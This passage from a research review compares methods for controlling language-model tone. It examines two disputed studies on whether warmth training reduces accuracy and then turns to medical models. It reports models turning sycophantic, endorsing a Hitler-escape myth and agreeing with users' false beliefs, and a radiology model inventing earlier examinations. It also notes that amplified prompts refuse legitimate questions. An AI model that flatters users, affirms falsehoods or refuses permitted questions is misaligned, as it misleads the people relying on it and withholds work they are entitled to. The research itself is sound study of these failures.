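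The evidence that MAT-STEER preserves general ability is also weaker than it looks. In the main test, the steered model wrote answers to questions from TruthfulQA, one of the datasets used to train the steering. Better answers to these questions suggest that the steering worked, but they are little evidence that the model kept its arithmetic ability or medical knowledge.

### Asking for a particular strength

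A deployer may want fairly brief answers, not the briefest possible. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, treat this as reaching a target. Their method, Pre-Control, trains a small network $V$ to predict an answer's final score from the model's activations partway through writing it. At each token, it adjusts the activation $h$ to bring the prediction closer to the target $\tau$:

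$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\, \nabla_h \big(V(h) - \tau\big)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the target for verbosity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If $V$ predicts 0.8, the update pushes the score down, and if it predicts 0.3, the update pushes the score up. At exactly 0.5 the update is zero. Ordinary steering has no such stopping point and pushes in the same direction regardless.

The experiments set a whole-number target from 0 to 4 for each of five attributes. One HelpSteer2 target was 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Among prompts where Llama-3.2-3B had originally missed this target, Pre-Control hit all five scores 8.0% of the time, compared with 5.4% for writing the target scores into the prompt and 5.2% for MAT-STEER. Across two models, two datasets and four targets, success rates ranged from 6.6% to 30.7% for Pre-Control and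 from 2.2% to 9.5% for prompting.

Matching five scores exactly is a strict test. A method that got each one right 60% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 8% of the time. But for Llama-3.2-3B on that first target, the methods also barely reduced the average distance from the target scores. The gaps across the five attributes added up to 2.19 points without control, 2.17 with prompting and 2.16 with Pre-Control. The reported gain of "up to 5.1×" over the best baseline doesn't match the main results, where the largest such ratio is about 2.7.

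A reward model supplied the scores for training $V$, so any errors in its correctness or verbosity scores also affect the control. Some targets also set correctness to a middling level, which few deployers would want. A better test of style control would vary verbosity and complexity while requiring full correctness.

### Controlling each turn with Retcon

A tutor may need to change difficulty from one reply to the next, even when the conversation so far has set a different level. *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with text alone. Before each new reply, a program inserts labels into the conversation history giving the measured difficulty of earlier turns, then ends the prompt with a label for the difficulty of the next reply. If the tutor's last two replies measured A2 and B1 on the European scale of language levels, the prompt includes those replies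 with their labels, followed by the label for the target level, such as C1.

The labels resemble SteerLM's control tokens, which also go before each answer. But here the model infers their meaning from the examples in its context, so the language model needs no training. The method does need a scorer that runs during the conversation.

Kogan and colleagues wrote 20 conversations of 20 turns each, using half as examples and half for testing. They asked a Gemini Pro model for replies at each of six levels, from A1 to C2. The errors below are measured in levels and are the square roots of the mean squared errors they reported.

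| Prompt | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.27 |
| Retcon, no example conversations | 0.91 |
| Ordinary examples, best result | 0.81 |
| Retcon with examples, best result | 0.74 |

Most of Retcon's improvement over a plain instruction came without any example conversations, because the current conversation supplied the examples. With 100 ordinary examples, the mean squared error was still 0.70, compared with 0.56 for Retcon with a similar number of labelled turns.

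The same classifier labelled the examples and scored the replies. If it mistakes long words for difficult language, Retcon will lead the model to use long words, and those replies will still score well. The classifier's mean squared error, up to 0.4 when a language expert checked it, may also account for much of the error in the table. The test covered only one model and one task, in English. The earlier turns were also fixed, whereas in a live conversation a poorly judged reply would affect what the learner says next.

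Dong and colleagues' method can make written instructions more dependable too. They worded the IFEval requirements in five ways for Qwen-2.5-7B. Without amplification, strict accuracy ranged from 57% to 64% depending on the wording. At $\alpha = 1$ it ranged from 65% to 69%, so the wording mattered less and every version improved.

### What users do with the controls

Bo and colleagues gave 14 people four versions of a chatbot built on Gemma-2-9B. One was an ordinary chat. Another had a slider for the steering strength, a third set the strength by asking users to choose between pairs of answers, and the last inferred it from their messages. Participants first rated their own preferences, such as for luxury or low cost. They then planned a holiday, chose a present, looked for restaurants and picked recipes, using a different version for each task.

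The steered versions matched these preferences better than the ordinary chat. Participants disagreed about which interface was best, depending on how much they valued control, ease of use and seeing what the chatbot had inferred. The study had only 14 participants, so it suggests that no single control suits everyone but can't establish how common each preference is. Everyone used the ordinary chat first, so practice may have improved the results for the steered versions. In simulated conversations, the same Gemma model adapted to written feedback so well that learned steering gave no significant benefit.

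The study steered the content of recommendations, not their tone. This difference matters most for the version that learns from the user's messages, because it changes the steering strength whenever the user sounds dissatisfied. That is sensible when the trait is a restaurant's price, but if the trait were agreement, the same rule would make the chatbot more agreeable each time a user disliked a correction.

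### The missing comparison

Few studies compare prefix-tuning, control tokens and preference fine-tuning on the same style, and none of the comparisons above includes all three. Nguyen and colleagues mention prefix-tuning only as a prompting technique, which they contrast with their own work on activations, and they use LoRA to represent methods that train few parameters. Zhang and colleagues discuss control tokens and reward-conditioned training but leave them out of their experiments because, they argue, these methods need costly retraining. Kogan and colleagues tested Retcon only against other prompts, because fine-tuning is expensive and unavailable to many users. Cost and availability are reasonable grounds for choosing a method, but they don't show how well a prefix or a control token would hold a tone.

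A fair comparison would train each method on the same conversations for the same model and style, include a carefully written system prompt, and report a full control–capability curve for each. It would also repeat the measurements on new topics and in long conversations with users who push back. Until someone does this, a deployer has to choose mainly by practical constraints and known failures. The storage figures below assume a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

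| Method | Access needed | Data | Switch per request? | Storage | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text interface | None | Yes | A few sentences | Trained defaults or a user's request can override it |
| Retcon | Text interface and a scorer | Example conversations (optional) | Yes | Example conversations | Long prompts; copies the scorer's mistakes |
| Amplified system prompt | Output logits | None | Yes | Two prompts | Refuses legitimate questions at high strength; doubles computation |
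| Prefix | Keys and values in every layer | Example answers | Yes | 5.2 million numbers for 20 positions | Selects existing skills better than it teaches new ones |
| Steering token | Input embeddings | Questions with example answers | Yes | 4,096 numbers | Results depend on order when combining several |
| Control token | Weights, for training | Answers with attribute labels | Yes, among trained labels | One model for all labels | Unfamiliar labels are unreliable; linked traits change together |
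| Preference fine-tuning | Weights, for training | Pairs of answers | Only by swapping models or LoRA additions | A full model or a LoRA addition | Can teach flattery or length along with the style |
| Activation steering | Activations while the model runs | Contrasting examples | Yes | One vector per trait | Can destroy accuracy when applied at every token |
| Weight edit | Weights | Instructions run with and without a style prompt | Only by swapping weights | An edited model or one vector | Lowers truthfulness scores; fails on detailed roles |

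## Does a warmer tone cost accuracy?

Two studies tested whether a warmer model stays as accurate, and they disagree. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) conclude in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that warmth training makes models less accurate. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that fine-tuning on the same conversations lowers accuracy similarly without any change of tone.

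### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users, containing 3,667 answers. They sampled equally from factual, creative, technical and advice requests, refusals, and everything else. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in a warmer tone without changing the facts, then compared only 50 of the rewrites with the originals. If GPT-4o had distorted the facts in 2% of answers, a sample of 50 would have had a 36% chance of missing every case.

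They used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. They tested each model after two passes through the data, because its warmth rose little after that.

The test questions came from four sets: general knowledge (TriviaQA), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), medical exams (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The researchers reworded the medical questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. According to a preprint of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an answer counted as right if any part of it agreed with the correct answer, so a warm reply that hedged between truth and falsehood could still pass. GPT-4o's marks matched those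 of two human markers 90% and 86% of the time.

The University of Oxford press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker on 30 April 1945. The warm version answered that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

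Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average rise of 7.43 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the question sets, and the average relative increase was 60%.

The researchers then gave each question an extra sentence about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model or how much was at stake. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

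In another condition, the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In the preprint's analysis, the gap was already 7.6 points without a stated belief, so only about 3.4 of the 11 points reflect extra sycophancy.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

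The study's abstract and press release both say that warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 points higher. The average increase, 7.43 points, is below that range. Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint gives results for each model, and the table shows how many points each model's error rate rose, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Question alone | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
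|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

The rise reaches 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition, most of them in Qwen and Mistral-Small. The "10 to 30" figure therefore fairly describes the worse cases in the more susceptible models but overstates the typical effect.

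The average for sadness also combines very different results. Sadness more than doubled Qwen's gap but narrowed those of GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, was also less affected than most, but its error rate on unmodified questions still rose from 8.2% to 12.2%.

### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations, including a general loss of ability. They found comparable scores before and after warmth training on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that Llama 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. The preprint's figures also show a smaller drop for GPT-4o on MMLU, from 84.3% to 82.2%, with margins of error that don't overlap.

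Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but the two warm Llama models refused far fewer ordinary medical questions. The original Llama 8B declined to answer 708 of 14,000 medical prompts, and the warm version declined 56. For Llama 70B, the number fell from 633 to 50. The researchers left refusals out of the medical scores, so the warm Llamas were scored on some questions that the originals had declined. That could have slightly inflated the accuracy gap for those two models, but Qwen and Mistral-Small had larger gaps on unmodified questions without a similar fall in refusals.

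Answer length explains little of the effect of warmth training on accuracy. Warm answers were shorter than the original ones, averaging 734 characters against 877, and longer answers were slightly more accurate, but adjusting for length reduces the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold answers, which were direct and emotionally neutral. GPT-4o produced these by removing the warmth from the rewritten conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. On unmodified questions, the cold Qwen was right 81.4% of the time and the warm Qwen 73.0%. The cold Llama 70B was right 85.4% of the time and the warm one 73.7%.

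The cold models are an imperfect control, however. Cold training raised Llama 70B's accuracy by seven points, so practice at giving direct answers seems to have helped it. Such a benefit could hide damage from fine-tuning. The GPT-4o comparison is also uneven, because the researchers used a lower learning rate for the cold version than the warm one.

Finally, they put the warmth instructions in a system prompt without changing the weights. The losses were smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. The published paper reports accuracy falling by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B when the user stated a false belief. In the preprint's averages over the four question sets, the warm prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.1 points on unmodified questions and 9.3 points with a false belief. Llama 70B gained 4.4 points on unmodified questions and stayed level with a false belief.

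### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence that warmth is the cause unless researchers also train a model on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. The drop could come from distribution shift, since the training data consists of long chats and the tests are mostly single questions.

They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions of it. The first kept ChatGPT's original answers. The second used warm rewrites based on the instructions in Ibrahim and colleagues' system prompt. The third used rewrites whose tone depended on the subject. They trained three models of about 8 billion weights on each version: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, and a Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason like its R1 model.

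The table shows how many percentage points each score changed after fine-tuning. MASK uses prompts that pressure the model, such as a request for an article proving that the Moon landing was a hoax. It then checks whether the reply contradicts the answer the model gives when asked neutrally.

| Test | Llama, original answers | Llama, warm | Qwen3, original answers | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, original answers | DeepSeek, warm |
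|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| GSM8K (maths) | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

Training on the original answers clearly did harm, often as much as training on the warm ones. In 30 comparisons, covering three models on the full suite's ten tests other than empathy, the warm model beat the control 16 times, lost 11 times and tied three times. Llama is a partial exception, because its warm version lost six of its ten. Still, a developer who saw only the harm to the warm models would have wrongly attributed all of it to tone.

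### Why the two controls disagree

The first study trained its cold models on the same conversations as its warm ones. If the choice of conversations fully explained the disagreement between the two studies, the cold models should have lost accuracy too, but they mostly didn't. The disagreement must come at least partly from how the studies trained and tested their models.

One difference between the studies is that Shi and colleagues' control model learned to imitate ChatGPT's original wording, while the warm answers had been rewritten. Their comparison therefore mixes the effects of tone and rewriting. If the rewriting model improved old, mediocre answers, that could have offset some of the harm from warmth. In the first study, GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold answers.

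The reply's models also had more training. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on 1,617 conversations twice, while Shi and colleagues trained on 15,870 once, at double the learning rate. More training on unsuitable data can make a model forget more, and the maths scores are consistent with this. Training on original answers lowered the GSM8K score of the reply's Llama by 14 points, whereas warmth training lowered the score of the first study's Llama 8B by only two. DeepSeek's reasoning model may have been especially vulnerable, because ordinary ChatGPT answers don't contain the long working-out it had learned to produce.

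Model size matters as well. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both studies fine-tuned. In the first study, its accuracy hardly changed on unmodified questions but fell when the user was sad or mistaken. Shi and colleagues' finding that warmth adds little to an 8-billion-weight model's errors on standard tests is therefore consistent with the earlier result for that model. They didn't fine-tune anything as large as the Qwen and Mistral models that lost the most accuracy on unmodified questions in the first study.

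Their tests also leave less room for tone to affect an answer. TruthfulQA, MedQA and two other tests in their suite are multiple choice, and their sample maths prompt requires a bare number in a fixed format. In the first study, models answered the same medical and truthfulness questions in free text, and their scores changed little on MMLU, which is multiple choice. A warm model might pick the right option from a list but soften or blur the same answer when writing a paragraph.

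Multiple choice can't be the whole explanation, though. In Medical-o1, another of the reply's tests, models write medical answers, which GPT-4o compares with reference answers. The warm models scored only 0 to 2 points below the control. Fine-tuning had lowered their scores by 2 to 14 points, so nearly all of that loss occurred without any change of tone.

The reply didn't repeat the test with false factual beliefs either. In its sycophancy test, the user gives an opinion on philosophy, politics or language research before the model is asked for its own. The original models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time, so warmth could raise that rate only slightly.

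### The cost of different warm prompts

Shi and colleagues also tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. These results bear on the dispute because a system prompt involves no training, so fine-tuning can't have caused any loss of accuracy. The table shows Llama's results for four of the prompts. The empathy score is GPT-4o's 1-to-5 rating of answers to mental-health questions from CounselBench, and the other columns show the percentage correct.

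| System prompt | Empathy | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Medical-o1 | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no emotional language | 3.47 | 74.3 | 55.0 | 43.4 | 39.0 |
| Deep compassion above all else | 4.69 | 67.7 | 51.6 | 33.7 | 39.0 |
| The user's closest friend, from the first study | 4.67 | 57.9 | 42.6 | 21.7 | 64.6 |
| Accuracy first, then warmth | 3.78 | 79.9 | 58.6 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

The closest-friend prompt halved Llama's accuracy on Medical-o1 and lowered it by 16 points on TruthfulQA. GPT-4o-mini was less affected in medicine but fell from 73.2% to 62.0% on TriviaQA, though chatty wording may explain some of that drop because the test requires an exact match. These results support the first study's claim that telling a model to be warm can reduce its accuracy.

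The compassion prompt and the closest-friend prompt got almost the same empathy score, but the friend prompt lowered accuracy by ten more points on TruthfulQA and twelve more on Medical-o1. Empathy alone can't account for that difference. The friend prompt also includes instructions to use casual language, asides and a sense of familiarity, and any of these might reduce accuracy. However, it raised Llama's maths score by 26 points. Shi and colleagues attribute this gain to the prompt's detailed instructions, which they say helped a weak model organise its work.

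The accuracy-first prompt tells the model to be warm where appropriate, but never to agree with a wrong claim. It raised empathy a little and improved all four accuracy scores in the table. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised empathy from 3.67 to 3.79 and TruthfulQA from 82.0% to 85.3%, but lowered maths from 91.5% to 88.6%. Warmth can therefore increase slightly without a general loss of accuracy, at least on these tests. No prompt combined a high empathy score with improved accuracy on every test.

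### Assigning a tone to each task

A prompt that tells the model when to be warm can reduce its empathy on emotional subjects. One prompt asked GPT-4o-mini for warmth on emotional subjects and plain answers on factual ones. The model's factual scores stayed close to or above the baseline, but its empathy score on the mental-health questions fell from 3.67 to 3.35. Shi and colleagues think the model over-applied the instruction to avoid unnecessary warmth.

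They therefore tried to train the distinction into the weights. They collected 4,803 prompts and assigned each source a tone: direct for maths, logic and law, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers in the assigned tones and another in which every answer was warm.

Both sets reduced accuracy much less than the ChatGPT conversations had. After training on the all-warm set, Llama lost only one point in maths and nothing on TruthfulQA, and DeepSeek's model lost nothing on either. Shi and colleagues conclude that the earlier losses came mainly from mismatched data.

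That conclusion is too strong, because many of the prompts came from the tests' own training sets, including those of GSM8K and MedQA. Training on similar questions could have offset any accuracy lost to the warmer tone.

The all-warm models also didn't become much warmer. Their CounselBench scores changed by +0.14 for Llama, +0.09 for DeepSeek and −0.39 for Qwen3. With warm rewrites of the ChatGPT conversations, the changes were +0.81, +0.94 and +0.05. The all-warm models did better on the researchers' other measures of empathy in 17 of 18 comparisons, but some of the gains are tiny.

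The test prompt may be part of the reason. On ten of the eleven tests, the untrained Llama's scores match those it got under the system prompt that forbids emotional language. If the trained models also ran under that prompt, they had instructions not to be warm during the tests.

The clearest sign of harm is the fall in honesty on MASK. Scores fell in all three all-warm models, by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen3 and 13 in DeepSeek's model. This experiment had no control with an unchanged tone, so the fall could be a general effect of fine-tuning. But the models with assigned tones were trained on the same prompts, also with answers written by GPT-4o, and they scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher than the all-warm ones. MASK has only 125 questions, so the smallest of these differences could be chance. The larger two are hard to explain unless the way GPT-4o wrote the answers played a part. The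 models may also have learned more than tone from the firm answers, which show a model correcting people.

Assigned tones also made the models slightly less sycophantic. Llama avoided siding with the user 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%. On MedQA, however, all three models scored two to four points lower with assigned tones than with uniform warmth. The researchers had chosen a professional tone for medicine because warm prompts had hurt clinical accuracy, so this result goes against their expectation. Assigned tones also lowered Llama's coding score from 43% to 32%, while uniform warmth raised it to 50%.

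### Emotional questions and empathy rewards

The first study found that sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark, EMOFACT, to examine how emotion affects accuracy. It takes 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one, producing 13,312 emotional versions. They ran it on Llama 8B and DeepSeek's model before training and after each version of the 4,803-prompt training.

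TriviaQA scores fell in all six models, but by no more than five points. Accuracy on Medical-o1, which tests medical reasoning, fell in five of the six. The largest single drop on any test was in the untrained Llama, which went from 43% to 29% on Medical-o1, partly because it sometimes answered a medical question by referring the user to crisis support. Llama scored 42% when the emotional sentence came before the question and 17% when it came after.

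The all-warm models were no more sensitive to emotion than the untrained ones. On Medical-o1, warm Llama lost four points and untrained Llama lost 14, while DeepSeek's model lost five points when warm and six when untrained. This is some evidence against a general rule that warmth makes a model more vulnerable to emotional messages. But it is a weak test of the original finding, because these models had gained so little warmth and had been trained on medical questions.

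Emotional messages also raised honesty on MASK in all six models, by 5 to 24 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that these messages trigger more careful answers. The models may instead be responding to the distress and neglecting the request for a false article. That would look more honest on this test, just as the referrals to crisis support looked like medical errors.

Their last training experiment rewarded empathy directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 prompts from emotional conversations. Another model scored each answer on understanding the user, expressing warmth and meeting unspoken needs. Smaller parts of the reward covered length and general quality.

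Empathy on CounselBench rose from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and MASK honesty from 26% to 20%, while maths stayed level and MedQA rose by two points. This resembles the first study's trade-off, but it comes from a single run on one model. No comparison run used a different reward on the same prompts, so the losses could as easily have come from the emotional training data as from the reward for empathy.

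### Whether the warmth score measures warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues tracked warmth during training with a score called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small, old language model, to compare a text's probability after openings such as "My friend said" with its probability after openings such as "The stranger said". Text that is more probable after the friend openings scores higher.

Shi and colleagues compared this score with human judgements. They had people rate the empathy of individual answers, then used each automatic measure to pick the more empathetic answer in a pair. SocioT matched the human ratings on 31% of pairs overall, compared with 78% for GPT-4o.

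SocioT failed mostly when the two answers differed in length. When one answer was empathetic and the other was short and neutral, it matched people's judgments only 12% of the time. When the answers were similar in length, it matched them 51% of the time, and the best measure reached only 61%. In a few hand-written examples, "OK." scored higher than a sympathetic two-sentence reply.

This bias could matter for the first study because its warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, so some of their rise in SocioT may reflect length. But SocioT was designed to detect the language of close relationships, while people in the reply's test were judging empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate their models' outputs, and the raters found the fine-tuned versions warmer. The weakness of SocioT makes it hard to say how much warmer each model became, and so whether Qwen lost more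 accuracy than GPT-4o because it had become warmer. It doesn't undermine the finding that the models made more errors, since the error counts don't use the score.

### Separating warmth from fine-tuning

Taken together, the studies show that both causes are real. Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 8B and GPT-4o-mini all lost accuracy on some tests when a system prompt told them to be warm, and no training data was involved. Three small models lost accuracy when they trained on ChatGPT's ordinary answers, and no added warmth was involved. What remains unknown is how much each cause contributed to the errors of the five warm models. Let $E$ be the error rate of the original model or of a model trained on a given set of answers. Then

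$$E_{\text{warm}} - E_{\text{original}} = (E_{\text{warm}} - E_{\text{neutral}}) + (E_{\text{neutral}} - E_{\text{original}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of tone and the second is the effect of fine-tuning. $E_{\text{neutral}}$ should come from a model trained on the same answers, rephrased by the same rewriter with their tone unchanged. Neither study measured it. On unmodified questions, Qwen 2.5 32B's error rate was 17.3% before fine-tuning, 27.0% after warm training and 18.6% after cold training. If the rate after neutral training were 20%, warmth would account for 7.0 of the 9.7 added percentage points and fine-tuning for 2.7. If it were 26%, fine-tuning would account for 8.7.

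To test whether a warmer tone lowers accuracy, researchers could train large and small models on the same conversations in their original form and rewritten to be warm, cold or neutral, with the same settings and several runs of each. They would need to ask the models the same questions in free-text and multiple-choice form, with and without the user expressing sadness or a mistaken belief, and have people rate the warmth of the answers.

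Training on a fifth version of the conversations could show why warmth reduces accuracy, if it does. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. If a model trained on these seemed just as warm and made no extra errors, the loss of accuracy would come from the habit of agreeing with people, which often accompanies warmth in the training data but doesn't have to.

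## Style control in medicine

Med-PaLM is the best-known use of a soft prompt in a high-stakes field. Google researchers introduced it in December 2022 and built it on Flan-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi et al., 2023) reports that Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of MedQA's exam questions correctly, a record at the time. But its longer answers to the public's health questions were much weaker, even when the prompt included sample answers.

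### Instruction prompt tuning

Ordinary prompt tuning replaces a written prompt with a soft prompt. Instruction prompt tuning uses both, so the model's input becomes

$$[\,s_1, \dots, s_p;\; E_w;\; E_x\,]$$

where $s_1$ to $s_p$ are learned vectors, $E_w$ stands for the embeddings of a written prompt and $E_x$ for those of the user's question. The learned vectors start as random numbers, and training adjusts only these while the model stays frozen. Singhal and colleagues trained one soft prompt for several collections of medical questions and gave each collection its own written prompt. The soft prompt could therefore capture what good medical answers have in common, while the written prompt described the particular task.

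The researchers chose this method because fine-tuning such a large model takes a lot of computing power and clinicians' time is expensive. Five clinicians wrote example answers to questions from three collections: common health searches, questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and questions about medicines. They dropped any question they couldn't answer well, for example because the necessary information wasn't known, which left 65 examples.

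The researchers then took 140 other questions from the same collections and got answers from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians. Nine different clinicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Five people without medical training rated how helpful the answers were.

| Rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
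| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

These improvements are large, but 65 answers can't have taught the model much medicine. The soft prompt probably drew out knowledge that Flan-PaLM already had. Clinicians found evidence of correctly recalled medical knowledge in 76.3% of Flan-PaLM's answers and 95.4% of Med-PaLM's. This fits the earlier finding that learned prompts are better at selecting a model's existing skills than at teaching it new ones.

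Incorrect content is the exception, rising from 16.1% to 18.7% of answers. That increase is only about four answers out of 140 and could easily be chance, but Med-PaLM clearly didn't approach the clinicians' 1.4%. At least 11% of its answers must have agreed with scientific consensus overall and still contained something wrong or inappropriate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt made answers more detailed, so they left out less but had more room for mistakes.

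Med-PaLM's results are weak evidence about style control. The clinicians' examples changed the manner and content of the answers together, and nobody rated warmth, directness or hedging. The test questions were new but came from the same collections as the training examples, so the test doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to other settings, such as a long conversation with a frightened patient. Also, only one clinician rated each answer.

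### What later medical models use

Later developers have mostly changed the model's weights. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) write that supervised fine-tuning is still the dominant method for medical models, but that limited data and incomplete supervision have led developers to rely increasingly on further training, such as DPO and reinforcement learning.

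Fine-tuning has also become cheap for small models. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters in under an hour, for less than $10 of computing time. The cost that led Google's researchers to use a soft prompt matters much less at that size. These studies don't compare soft prompts with fine-tuning, so they don't show that soft prompts work less well in medicine.

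According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers, and a network of over 260 physicians helps define what a good answer looks like. OpenAI uses their feedback to guide ChatGPT's responses and to set criteria for testing it, but the announcement doesn't name the training method.

### Preference training on clinical tasks

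Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, tested whether DPO adds anything after supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on four kinds of clinical task, with at most 4,500 training examples each. For triage, the models sorted patients' messages by whether a doctor or a medical assistant should reply, and by whether the message was urgent. The table gives Llama's score first and Mistral's second. A perfect F1 score is 1.

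| Task | Original model | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying urinary tract infections (F1) | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.97 |
| Open-ended exam questions (correct) | 7% / 22% | 28% / 33% | 36% / 40% |
| Summarising hospital discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4.11 / 3.93 | 4.21 / 3.98 | 4.34 / 4.08 |
| Choosing who should reply (F1) | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.66 |
| Judging urgency (F1) | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.85 |

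(The paper's abstract gives Mistral's SFT score for choosing who should reply as 0.52.)

SFT was enough for identifying infections, where a fixed rule determined the answer. DPO helped most with choosing who should reply, which depends on less explicit criteria. DPO took two to four times as much computing time as SFT. Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations while DPO allows deeper comprehension, but they can't confirm this from their scores. A simpler explanation is that DPO had more to learn from, because its training data also included wrong answers.

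Summarising is the task closest to style, and its results are the hardest to interpret because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the trained models. Llama 2 wrote the rejected summaries. DPO may have made the summaries more useful to doctors, or it may only have made them sound more like GPT-4. The gain over SFT was small, at 0.13 points for Llama and 0.10 for Mistral.

DPO can also correct a specific fault in a model's writing. *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a review, describes work by Banerjee and colleagues on a model that writes reports on medical images. The model tended to compare an image with earlier examinations that it had invented. Radiologists normally make such comparisons when an earlier scan exists, so the model had learned the style of their reports without having the facts to support it. DPO on preference pairs selected with GPT-4's help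 trained the model to avoid these comparisons without reducing its clinical accuracy.

#### Ranking more than two answers

DPO learns from pairs, but a rater who puts four answers in order provides more information than one who picks between two. Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RGPO*, use such rankings to train models in clinical reasoning. For each question, the model writes five chains of reasoning, and a language model scores each chain on coverage, factual accuracy and redundancy. After converting these scores to values between 0 and 1, they rank the chains by

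$$p_{\text{cov}} \times p_{\text{fact}} \times (1 - p_{\text{red}})$$

and keep the best four for training.

Multiplying the scores is meant to stop a chain from making up for poor accuracy with good coverage or brevity, but it does so completely only when a score is zero. Suppose two chains both score 0.8 for coverage. One scores 0.8 for accuracy but has a redundancy of 0.5, so its product is 0.32. The other scores 0.6 for accuracy but has a redundancy of 0.2, so its product is 0.38. The less accurate chain ranks higher because it is more concise. A developer who wants brevity without this trade-off could first discard any chain below a minimum accuracy and then rank the rest.

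Hsu and colleagues report that their model with 2 billion weights outperformed models with 7 to 20 billion, including some trained for medicine. These results concern clinical reasoning, not how the model interacts with patients. The paper cites Med-PaLM as an example of preference training, although Med-PaLM's soft prompt was trained on example answers, not on comparisons between answers.

#### When DPO goes wrong

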